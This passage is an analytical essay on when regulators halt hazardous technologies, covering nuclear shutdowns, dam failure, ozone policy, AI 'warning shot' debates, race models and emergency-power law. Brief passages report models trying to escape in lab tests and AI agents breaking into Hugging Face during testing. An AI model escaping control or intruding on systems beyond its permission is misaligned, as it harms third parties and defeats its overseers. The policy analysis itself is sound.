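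The halt lasted much longer than a month. The NRC let Maine Yankee restart on 24 May and the other three operating reactors in August, ending with Surry 1 on the 22nd. If the utilities' daily figures held throughout, replacement power cost them about $160 million. Yet Beaver Valley needed few repairs. According to the results available when the NRC answered Senator Hart, workers there had to modify six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one joint. About 95% of the stresses and loads that engineers recalculated met the limits for the design earthquake. Devanney, in *without regard to economic and social*, a later attack on the decision, puts the original loads at a third to a sixth of what they should have been. Both figures can be right, because engineers had built large margins into most of the supports.

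The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March, 15 days after the order. It had nothing to do with earthquakes, but later discussion of the five reactors took place in the aftermath of a partial core meltdown. Senator Hart later asked why the NRC had shut the five at once while letting some reactors of the Three Mile Island type keep running for weeks after the accident. The NRC conceded that the problem at Three Mile Island was real and the earthquake problem hypothetical. But it said a single earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the protection against it, whereas the Three Mile Island accident had required several failures in a particular order. The agency had therefore judged the earthquake risk to be at least as high.

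The NRC has not ordered shutdowns over every earthquake problem. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019), the agency also ordered shutdowns over similar deficiencies at plants including San Onofre and Humboldt Bay in California, but let the state's Diablo Canyon plant keep operating with such problems unresolved. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, and the NRC's position was that Diablo Canyon could withstand shaking from a newly found fault nearby. The agency also did not order more shutdowns in 1979 when it learned that about two dozen plants had used some version of the faulty method, half of them extensively. At a few of those plants, the owners shut down voluntarily or the NRC used a less formal measure than an order.

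### Flaws in Belgian steel

The Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2 first came to their regulator's attention because of a search for a different problem. In the summer of 2012 their operator, Electrabel, examined Doel 3 with ultrasound to look for cracks just under the vessel's stainless steel lining. The test found about 8,000 indications, or echoes that suggest a flaw, deeper in the steel. Inspectors found about 2,000 in Tihange 2, whose vessel came from the same Dutch manufacturer. Both reactors shut down for a second time in 2014, after tests on a piece of rejected steel.

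The reactors were already off for the inspection, so FANC, the Belgian regulator, only had to refuse permission to restart them. A reactor's designers must rule out vessel failure, because the emergency cooling systems cannot keep the fuel under water if the vessel breaks open.

Electrabel argued that hydrogen had formed the flaws when the steel cooled at the forge in the 1970s, so the reactors had run with them for about 30 years. Most of the flaws were a centimetre or two across and lay almost parallel to the vessel's surface. Pressure inside a vessel stretches its wall lengthwise and around its circumference, which does little to pull open a crack lying in that plane. FANC asked its own experts and an international panel to review the argument, then allowed both reactors to restart in May 2013. It also required further tests, one of which produced the brittle result of 2014.

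With the more sensitive settings, the count had risen to 13,047 indications at Doel 3 and 3,149 at Tihange 2 by the second restart. Before agreeing to that restart, FANC had Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States repeat Electrabel's calculations. Together, the two halts kept each reactor off for well over two years.

Shutting down Doel 3 and Tihange 2 strained Belgium's electricity supply. Each reactor supplied about 1,000 megawatts, and in the autumn of 2014, when sabotage had put a third large reactor out of action, the government drew up plans for rotating power cuts. German officials, however, thought the regulator had been too lenient. Germany's environment minister asked Belgium in April 2016 to switch both reactors off until further investigations were complete, and FANC refused. The Aachen region, about 60 kilometres from Tihange, went to court to have Tihange 2 closed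 and lost in 2020. Doel 3 closed in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, under Belgium's law on phasing out nuclear power.

### Excess carbon in French reactors

In April 2015 the French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), announced that parts of the vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville contained too much carbon. When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in the part that solidifies last. The forge is supposed to cut that part away. If some remains, the finished piece has a harder but less tough zone, where a crack could spread if cold water suddenly hit the hot metal.

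ASN asked Électricité de France (EDF), which operates all of France's power reactors, to look for the same problem in plants already running. EDF found that the rounded bottoms of the steam generators in 18 of its 58 reactors might contain excess carbon. These parts hold radioactive water at high pressure. The specification allowed up to 0.22% carbon, and some parts from a Japanese forge measured close to 0.4%.

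EDF checked most of the reactors during planned outages. On 18 October 2016 ASN ordered it to test the remaining five within three months rather than wait for their next scheduled stops, which forced EDF to shut them down at the start of winter. No steam generator had failed. On 5 December ASN accepted EDF's general safety case for most of the affected reactors, on condition that operators limit rapid temperature changes, and the reactors restarted over the following months. Separately, ASN had suspended the certificate for one of Fessenheim 2's steam generators because the French forge at Le Creusot had not made a part as declared, and that reactor stayed off from June 2016 until April 2018.

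EDF cut its forecast of nuclear output for the year, wholesale electricity prices in France rose sharply that autumn, and the grid operator warned that a cold spell could force it to cut demand. ASN had stopped the last five reactors anyway, after it and EDF saw the results from the others.

### Davis-Besse, where the regulator waited

The Davis-Besse reactor, near Toledo, Ohio, is the best-known case of a regulator choosing to wait when it had a warning and the power to act. Control rods enter this type of reactor through metal tubes, called nozzles, welded into the vessel's lid. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles. If such a crack went most of the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

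In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have this cracking, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's design was similar to Oconee's, and its lid had spent long enough at high temperature for cracks to be likely. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. Inspecting the nozzles properly required shutting down the reactor, and a separate shutdown meant buying replacement power.

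Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that by late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not carried out the inspection. In November NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse by the end of the year. Managers then accepted a compromise date of 16 February, and the NRC did not issue the order. In the meantime FirstEnergy agreed to run the reactor slightly cooler and to assign an operator to emergency cooling. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream that senior officials had overridden their own engineers. Brian Sheron of the NRC denied this and said the December date had never been a legal requirement.

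The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed, and inspectors found cracked nozzles. In early March, one nozzle shifted while workers were repairing it. Beside it they found a cavity about six inches (15 centimetres) deep, where boric acid in leaking water had eaten through the carbon steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel liner about 3/16 of an inch thick held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, and the liner had bulged. Nobody was hurt. The reactor stayed shut down for two years, and FirstEnergy spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement power.

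In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General reported that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. He also found that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when it needed only to find that it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the report's conclusions. Sheron had already argued that managers had weighed the safety question on its merits.

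Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed how the NRC had reached its decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). GAO described the corrosion as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island and found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant. Officials had instead used guidance for deciding whether to let a plant change the terms of its licence, and had not consistently followed it or recorded how they applied it. They had also used a risk estimate that GAO judged too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted.

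GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC declined because it considered its existing rules and procedures sufficient. In its comments on the draft, the NRC (2004) also objected that GAO had not given a balanced account of its actions. The staff were worried about a nozzle breaking off and did not know about the cavity, although there had been signs for years. Rust had been clogging filters inside the reactor building since 1999, and GAO found that inspectors knew of indications of leakage and corrosion but did not grasp their importance.

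In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid.

The compromise delayed the inspection by 47 days. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, so an order in December would have revealed the cavity only a little sooner. But neither the company nor the NRC knew then how much steel remained, so nobody could have known that the liner would last another seven weeks.

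### Edenville Dam, where the halt left the hazard standing

Edenville Dam in Michigan, built in the 1920s, had a federal licence to generate electricity. Its spillways, the gates that release floodwater, could pass only about half of the largest flood engineers thought possible at the site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires dams like Edenville, whose failure would endanger people downstream, to handle that flood. FERC had pressed successive owners to enlarge the spillways since the 1990s. The last owner, Boyce Hydro, said it could not afford the work. In November 2017 FERC ordered Boyce to stop generating electricity, and in September 2018 it revoked the licence.

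Revoking the license barred the owner from selling the dam's power, the main source of income that could have paid for new spillways. It also ended FERC's authority, because the commission regulates licensed hydroelectric projects and Edenville was no longer one. Responsibility moved to the state of Michigan, which required such dams to pass only half of the largest possible flood. The spillways that had violated the federal rule met or nearly met the state's requirement. The dam still held back a full lake, and residents around the lake wanted the water kept high.

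On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, part of the dam's earth embankment gave way. The flood overwhelmed Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, but nobody died.

FERC's concern about the spillways was that a great flood would pour over the top of the dam and wash it away, but the dam failed in a different way. An independent forensic team reported in 2022 that the lake had risen several feet above its normal level but had not flowed over the embankment where it failed. Loose, waterlogged sand inside the embankment had suddenly lost its strength and behaved like a liquid, a process called static liquefaction. The two problems were connected, since larger spillways would have kept the lake lower that day, but fixing the spillways would have left the weak sand in place.

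Halting a reactor removes much of the danger because the fuel stops producing most of its heat. At the Edenville dam, the danger came from the weight of the water, so shutting off the turbines did not reduce it. FERC would have had to get the lake drained or the dam rebuilt, but it gave up its power to order either when it revoked the licence.

### What the successful halts shared

In the 1979 order and the Belgian and French halts, each regulator had a written limit, a defect that engineers could measure or recalculate, and its own experts who could check the operator's case. Each halt covered a minority of the country's reactors, and the operators knew what they had to do to reopen. These features could plausibly explain the halts, but most were also present at Davis-Besse, where the regulator did not order a shutdown.

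According to NIRS, the plant's licence conditions required operators to begin shutting down within six hours of determining that the reactor was leaking. This limit was stricter than anything the NRC relied on in 1979, but it applied only after someone established that there was a leak, and the company had not looked closely enough to do so.

The defect at Davis-Besse was as measurable as the Belgian flaws, but the NRC could not find out more without the shutdown it was trying to justify, which probably decided the matter. It knew of cracks at another plant and had a ranking that placed Davis-Besse among the plants most likely to have them. In 1979, by contrast, engineers could test the suspect program in an office while most of the reactors were running. Electrabel ran its ultrasound during a scheduled outage, and ASN had results from reactors that were already off before it stopped the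 last five.

The NRC had experts, and its own staff drafted the order, but they depended on FirstEnergy for information about the lid, and some of it was false. The NRC inspector in 1978 had also received a wrong explanation from an owner, but he could keep asking until someone explained the calculations. No one outside the plant could calculate the condition of a lid covered in boric acid.

The number of reactors cannot explain why officials did not halt Davis-Besse either, because it was a single plant. France had 18 affected reactors out of 58, and ASN still acted, though it could spread the work out. Having only one plant at stake may even have made a halt less likely. The 1979 order treated five reactors alike, whereas at Davis-Besse officials could negotiate a date with one company over its particular circumstances.

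It was also clear what FirstEnergy's plant had to do to restart, since other plants had inspected and repaired their nozzles. FirstEnergy was going to do the same within months, so the argument seemed to be only about timing, and managers could treat a few more weeks of operation as a reasonable concession. At Edenville, by contrast, Boyce Hydro knew what FERC wanted but said it had no money to do it.

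The cases differed most clearly in who had to prove what. In 1979 the NRC suspended operation until the owners showed that their pipes were sound. Kenneke noted that the owners, not the agency's staff, had to prove any solution they proposed. FANC and ASN took the same approach. Davis-Besse kept running while officials debated whether they had enough evidence to stop it, and the FAA took a similar position on the 737 MAX after the first crash.

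Early shutdowns were not clearly justified in every case. The reactors in the three successful cases went back into service with modest repairs or none, and their owners could fairly say that the public had paid for shutdowns over a danger that proved smaller than regulators had feared. At Davis-Besse, where the regulator waited, the damage was far worse than anyone had suspected. With so few cases, this difference may be due to chance.

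## Why does an accident win support for a halt when a warning does not?

The regulators who closed reactors over a calculation or a steel sample already had the legal power to do so and did not need the public's agreement. A halt is harder to win when it needs a new law, a treaty or a politician willing to take the blame for its cost. Political scientists and psychologists have several explanations for why accidents help win support, and these lead to different expectations about AI.

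### Events that open the agenda

Governments attend to only a few problems at a time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. These conditions usually develop separately. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and people who have promoted a proposal for years try to present it as a solution to the current problem. An accident can draw attention to a problem, but major change also requires that someone already have a remedy.

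Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events." Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and affects a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. But the company learns of an internal finding first, the regulator perhaps next and the public last, so the people who would pay for a halt can prepare their case before anyone else knows there is a question. Convair's managers could treat the warning about the DC-10's cargo door as a private dispute over liability because no outsider had read it.

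Birkland also found that an event's effect depends on who is organised to use it. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake policy, but no comparable group pressed for hurricane policy. Congress had argued for about 14 years over a law on liability for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

### Signals and cascades

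The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People's ratings of hazards vary mainly with two factors, how much dread a hazard inspires and how unknown it seems. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many at once. Hazards seem unknown when they are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Slovic argued that an accident's social impact depends on what people think it signals. A train wreck that kills many may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people believe they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can change an industry if people see it as a sign of worse to come.

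By this theory, even a minor AI accident could have a large effect, because most people consider the technology new and poorly understood. The theory is compatible with people fearing hidden hazards, which are more frightening because they are invisible. But an accident adds evidence that the experts were wrong about their own system, which a warning from those same experts cannot easily provide.

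In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how belief in a danger spreads. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. If many people talk about a danger, others hear more examples, find it more plausible and repeat it. Some join in because they fear seeming callous, and activists or companies can deliberately amplify the process.

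A simple, vivid warning can set off a cascade of public alarm and win a halt without an accident, even when the danger may be small. In 1989 an American television programme publicised an environmental group's claim that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, could give children cancer. The evidence came from animal tests and calculations, and nobody could identify a child it had made ill. Apple sales fell, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States. Kuran and Sunstein considered the alarm excessive and wanted regulators to be better insulated from sudden public demands.

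### Near misses that look like successes

The same fault can cause a near miss or a disaster, so an organisation ought to learn from both. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from failures that chance averted. In one experiment, two groups received the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and made riskier choices.

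In later experiments about hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier near miss that had done no damage, told others about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and told the rest nothing about the past. Those told about the harmless near miss were the least likely to take protective measures. They were as willing to take risks in general as the other participants, but they were more optimistic, which partly explained the difference. People who had read about a near miss were also less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in natural disasters.

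A near miss can also make people less concerned about a hazard. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In a summary on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, the researchers call these "resilient" near misses and contrast them with "vulnerable" ones, in which the escape makes people feel exposed. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe (resilient) or that only the trees saved it (vulnerable).

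A warning can be as strong evidence of a bad design as an accident. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an aircraft door is badly designed and will open once in 100,000 flights, and a 90% chance that it is sound and will open once in 10 million. After 200,000 flights, one door has opened and the aircraft has landed safely. One opening is about 14 times likelier with the bad design than with the sound one, so the regulator should now put the chance of a bad design at about 61%. If half of such openings cause a crash, whichever design the door has, the figure would also be 61% after a crash. The safe landing is therefore no evidence that the door is sound. It should reassure the regulator only if they had also doubted whether an aircraft could survive an open door, and even then one landing would be weak evidence.

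These experiments do not fully explain how regulators behave. The DC-10 door failure of 1972 did obvious damage, yet the FAA settled for voluntary repairs. Officials also have engineers, lawyers and an industry to answer to, unlike individuals deciding whether to prepare for a storm.

The closest AI parallel to a harmless near miss is an evaluation in which a model attacks a simulated network and damages no real machine. One reader may conclude that the test environment worked as intended, and another that the model would have attacked a real network. The result alone is not enough to determine which reader is right.

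### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known case of governments restricting a profitable product before they were sure what harm it had done. CFCs were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Although their argument was theoretical, the weakest kind of evidence, the United States banned CFCs in 1978 in most spray cans, for which manufacturers had cheap alternatives.

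The industry resisted limits on other uses for another decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Computer models had not predicted this, and some scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. About two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments through the ozone hole that season announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

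The Antarctic ozone hole was something between a warning and an accident. Nobody could point to a victim, but the hole was sudden and large, and scientists could map it. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed to end production in later amendments, when the cause was no longer in serious doubt, so the restrictions roughly followed the strength of the evidence.

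The negotiators had other advantages. The United Nations Environment Programme had spent years preparing for an agreement, and countries had signed a framework convention in 1985. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes and had come to support international limits. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and allowed members to tighten the limits as the science improved. The ozone hole added urgency to an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's account would predict.

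### Disasters that changed little

Chernobyl is the usual example of an accident that forced governments to act. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had admitted anything. Within five months, countries had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying neighbours of nuclear accidents and one on assisting after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drafted them quickly because it already had lawyers and reactor experts, and its members included both Cold War blocs. Agreement was also easier because the fallout made the cause easy to trace and spread the harm across borders.

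Neither of the two conventions adopted after the Chernobyl accident stopped a reactor. The Soviet Union restarted the plant's other units, and the last of them closed only in 2000. The conventions show only that a disaster can bring cooperation on warnings and rescue, though people who hope that an AI disaster will bring a halt often cite them.

Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation in the United States and a new industry body to inspect plants, but no treaty, because the harm stayed within one country. Fukushima, in 2011, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet the IAEA's members responded with only a non-binding action plan. An existing agency and a clear cause were not enough to produce a binding agreement. Germany did close its seven oldest reactors within days of Fukushima, even though the accident had not changed those reactors. The country already had a strong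 anti-nuclear movement and had earlier passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

COVID-19 killed millions, and scientists still dispute whether it began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous were still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting frontier AI. Even a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic was alarming, but the dispute over the virus's origin had made the subject more partisan, so the pandemic may even have made restrictions harder to pass.

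Across these cases, governments acted most readily when an institution could draft rules, the cause was clear, harm crossed borders and a remedy was available. This is a rough pattern from a handful of famous events, and Fukushima fits it badly. AI would currently fall short on several of these conditions. No international body combines technical expertise in frontier AI with the standing the IAEA had in 1986. An AI-related disaster might also lack a clear cause, because a model, its developer, the company using it and a malicious user could all share responsibility.

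### The dispute over AI warning shots

In AI debates, a warning shot is a limited event that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. Some researchers expect an AI disaster short of catastrophe to frighten governments into cooperating, and some campaigners openly hope for one. Slovic's work partly supports this expectation, since a small accident with a poorly understood technology can have large political effects.

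Others argue that an event persuades only people who already have a way to interpret it. One campaigner for a pause imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and lets thousands of patients die. At first, hospitals would blame power failures and faulty software updates, and lawyers would favour whichever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have accepted another explanation. On this view, campaigners need to explain before the event what a dangerous system would look like and what governments should do about it. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes also supports this view.

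Past attacks on infrastructure suggest that public attention depends little on technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which impressed security specialists but few others. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the queues at petrol stations led the White House to intervene. An AI attack that caused similar queues would get attention, though voters might blame a foreign government or demand better AI for defence.

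Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book, doubt that an early disaster would even draw attention to the right danger. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think its first attack would leave no survivors to learn from it. Any disaster people could learn from would therefore come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could blame the terrorist and say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, developers could say that a smarter model would have detected it.

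If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also argues against this pessimism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. But the disaster would be weak evidence for such a ban, and opponents could attack it once the public looked more closely.

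Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier signs, such as models that tried to escape in contrived laboratory tests, as a collective shrug. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. The break-in was harder to dismiss as artificial, although the agents were being tested at the time.

Another view is that politicians don't need a disaster to support a halt, because an AI catastrophe would threaten them personally, as a war would. Supporters of this view point out that governments understood nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the United States used that understanding to build the bomb, partly for fear that Germany would build one first.

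### A race in which a bigger disaster changes nothing

A government could accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. In his model, two countries compete to deploy it. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system turns out safe, and D each country's loss if it does not. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

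first to deploy = πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other country = −(1 − π)D

Each country loses the same amount, D, in a disaster whichever of them deploys first, so D cancels when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Deploying first is therefore better whenever the prize, V, is greater than I/π, where I is the cost of deploying and π is the chance of winning the prize. If π is one half, I is 1 and D is 100, a country does better to deploy first when the prize is worth more than 2, but it can expect an overall gain only when the prize is worth more than 102. With a prize of 50, it expects to lose 26 by deploying and 50 by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A warning shot that raises D widens this region without making either country wait.

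The result depends on the assumption that a country that waits will certainly suffer its rival's deployment, with the same chance of disaster. To test it, let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the first country holds back. Waiting then costs q(1 − π)D on average, and deploying is better only when

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

With the same numbers, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if the probability is 90% and 52 if it is 50%. The threshold now also depends on D, so if a warning shot doubled D to 200, the threshold at 90% would rise from 12 to 22. Even slight doubt that the rival will deploy therefore lets fear of disaster restrain a country, though the prize may still be large enough to outweigh that fear.

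Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep going. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect peace to continue and a larger possible disaster does discourage a first strike. He accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leading country slow down while its rival is far behind, but expects a rush once the rival gets close. How much a warning shot matters therefore depends partly on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

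Whose system failed could matter too. Tan shows that a country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that this reason grows with D. A disaster caused by the rival's system could therefore speed up the race. By the same formula, a country whose own system failed might lose confidence in it and prefer to wait. Even without such comparisons, a disaster that lowered both countries' estimates of π would raise the basic threshold I/π, so some bad news still matters in the model.

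Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They model two states that each choose to race or to pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none. A state that pauses reduces the overall danger and may still win safely if it was far enough ahead, so pausing becomes the better choice for each state as the perceived harm from losing control rises. At intermediate levels of perceived harm, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state sees a chance to catch up.

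The two models disagree mainly about whether one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Tan's assumption suits rivals that are almost level and certain to deploy, while Roussel and colleagues' model suits a leading country with time to spare. Neither paper measures which better describes the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They take expert statements and polls as signs that fear of losing control is rising. Tan notes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. That fits his model, but it would also fit Roussel and colleagues' model if governments were not yet frightened enough.

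### Polls on stopping AI

American polls show wide support for caution, though their questions differ. Roussel and colleagues cite these results:

| Poll | What respondents were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute's account of polling on its 2023 letter | A six-month pause in AI development | About 60% in favour |
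| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% agreed |

The rise from 43% to 64% does not show a trend, because someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want proof of safety first. The 2025 proposal is also easy to accept because it mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI, and doesn't specify who would decide that a system was safe. Support might fall if the question mentioned a drawback. A poll result is also weak evidence of whether people would vote based on the issue.

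All three results predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot measure its effect on public opinion. A fair comparison would ask similar samples the same question before and after July 2026, preferably at several dates, because opinion might already have been changing. Even then, a rise in support for a halt could come from the break-in, from news coverage, or from politicians and AI executives who began calling for restraint at about the same time. Pollsters could partly separate these causes by comparing people who had and had not heard of the break-in, but people who follow AI news probably already held different views.

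One small survey shows that opinion can change without an accident. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people the same questions before and after a talk and a two-sided discussion of Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority went from 93% to 96%, a difference of only two or three people.

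The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, Soares had an interest in the result, and there was no comparison group of people who did not attend. The survey also measured opinion immediately after the event, when the arguments were fresh. Still, newcomers' views moved most, which suggests that they can change their minds about a latent hazard after hearing an argument. The survey did not measure whether they would still hold those views months later or accept the drawbacks of a halt.

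## What evidence do laws and courts require for a halt?

A regulator with the power to halt a technology still needs evidence that meets the statute's requirements. US officials can use emergency powers over aircraft, reactors, drugs and pesticides before anyone gets hurt. These powers differ in how likely the harm must be, how soon it must come and who must prove what.

### Four emergency powers

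The FAA has the shortest test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), it issues a directive when it finds that a product has an "unsafe condition" that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The regulation does not define "unsafe condition" or mention accidents or broken rules. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the Corrective Action Review Board decides whether an aircraft has an unsafe condition.

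The 737 MAX met this test four months before the FAA grounded it, when the agency issued a directive in November 2018 based on a finding that the aircraft was unsafe. The law left the choice of remedy to the FAA, which chose to send pilots a reminder instead of grounding the aircraft. A month later, staff presented their forecast of 15 crashes. The agency could then have grounded the aircraft without a new legal finding if it had judged that pilots would not cope.

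The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a licence over "potentially hazardous conditions" as well as violations. The licensee can normally contest an order before it takes effect, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if the licensee broke the rules wilfully. The licensee can then ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence.

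The licensee must present evidence for that claim, but the NRC's staff must persuade the officer that the staff's evidence is adequate. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) confirmed this division of the burden. The officer may not pause the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling against the staff does not take effect until the agency's commissioners have reviewed it.

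The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US agencies, interpreted "adequate evidence" in *Horne Brothers v. Laird*, a 1972 case about government contractors. It compared the standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest, which is more than an unsupported accusation but less than a trial demands. According to the NRC's Inspector General, agency officials had come to expect absolute proof, a far higher standard, by the time of Davis-Besse.

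In drug law, only the cabinet secretary responsible for health may suspend a drug's approval on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (1977) guides the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advising the secretary. Under this guidance, an imminent hazard can exist at any point in a chain of events that may end in harm, and it "is not essential" that the feared injury has happened. The FDA's head considers how many injuries to expect, and how severe and lasting they would be.

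Pesticide law also has an imminent hazard standard, but it takes the product's benefits into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend a pesticide only if its use during the time needed to cancel its registration would probably cause unreasonable harm, given the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. In August 2024 the EPA issued an emergency suspension of the weedkiller DCPA because it feared that exposure during pregnancy could disturb a fetus's thyroid hormones. Its main evidence was a study of rats, and it could act without finding a child whom the chemical had harmed. This was the agency's first emergency suspension in almost four decades, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*.

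### How near the harm must be

Judges have interpreted "imminent" danger to include harms further off than the minutes or days the word suggests in everyday speech. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked the EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides that farmers used on corn. Dieldrin stays in the environment for a long time and builds up in body fat, and high doses had produced signs of cancer in laboratory animals. In March 1971 the EPA began to cancel both registrations, which was likely to take more than a year, but refused to suspend them in the meantime. It argued that farmers put most of the chemicals into the ground, that use was falling, and that the concern rested mainly on "theoretical data".

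In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two of proceedings was enough. The test therefore depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes, so an agency can treat more hazards as imminent if its proceedings are slower.

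Leventhal sent the case back to the EPA without ordering a halt. He accepted that respectable scientists supported the agency's view of the danger, though others disputed it. He sent the case back because the EPA had announced that it would weigh harm against benefits and then discussed only the harm. He also pointed out that the agency could restrict certain uses or cap the quantities sold instead of choosing between a full suspension and none.

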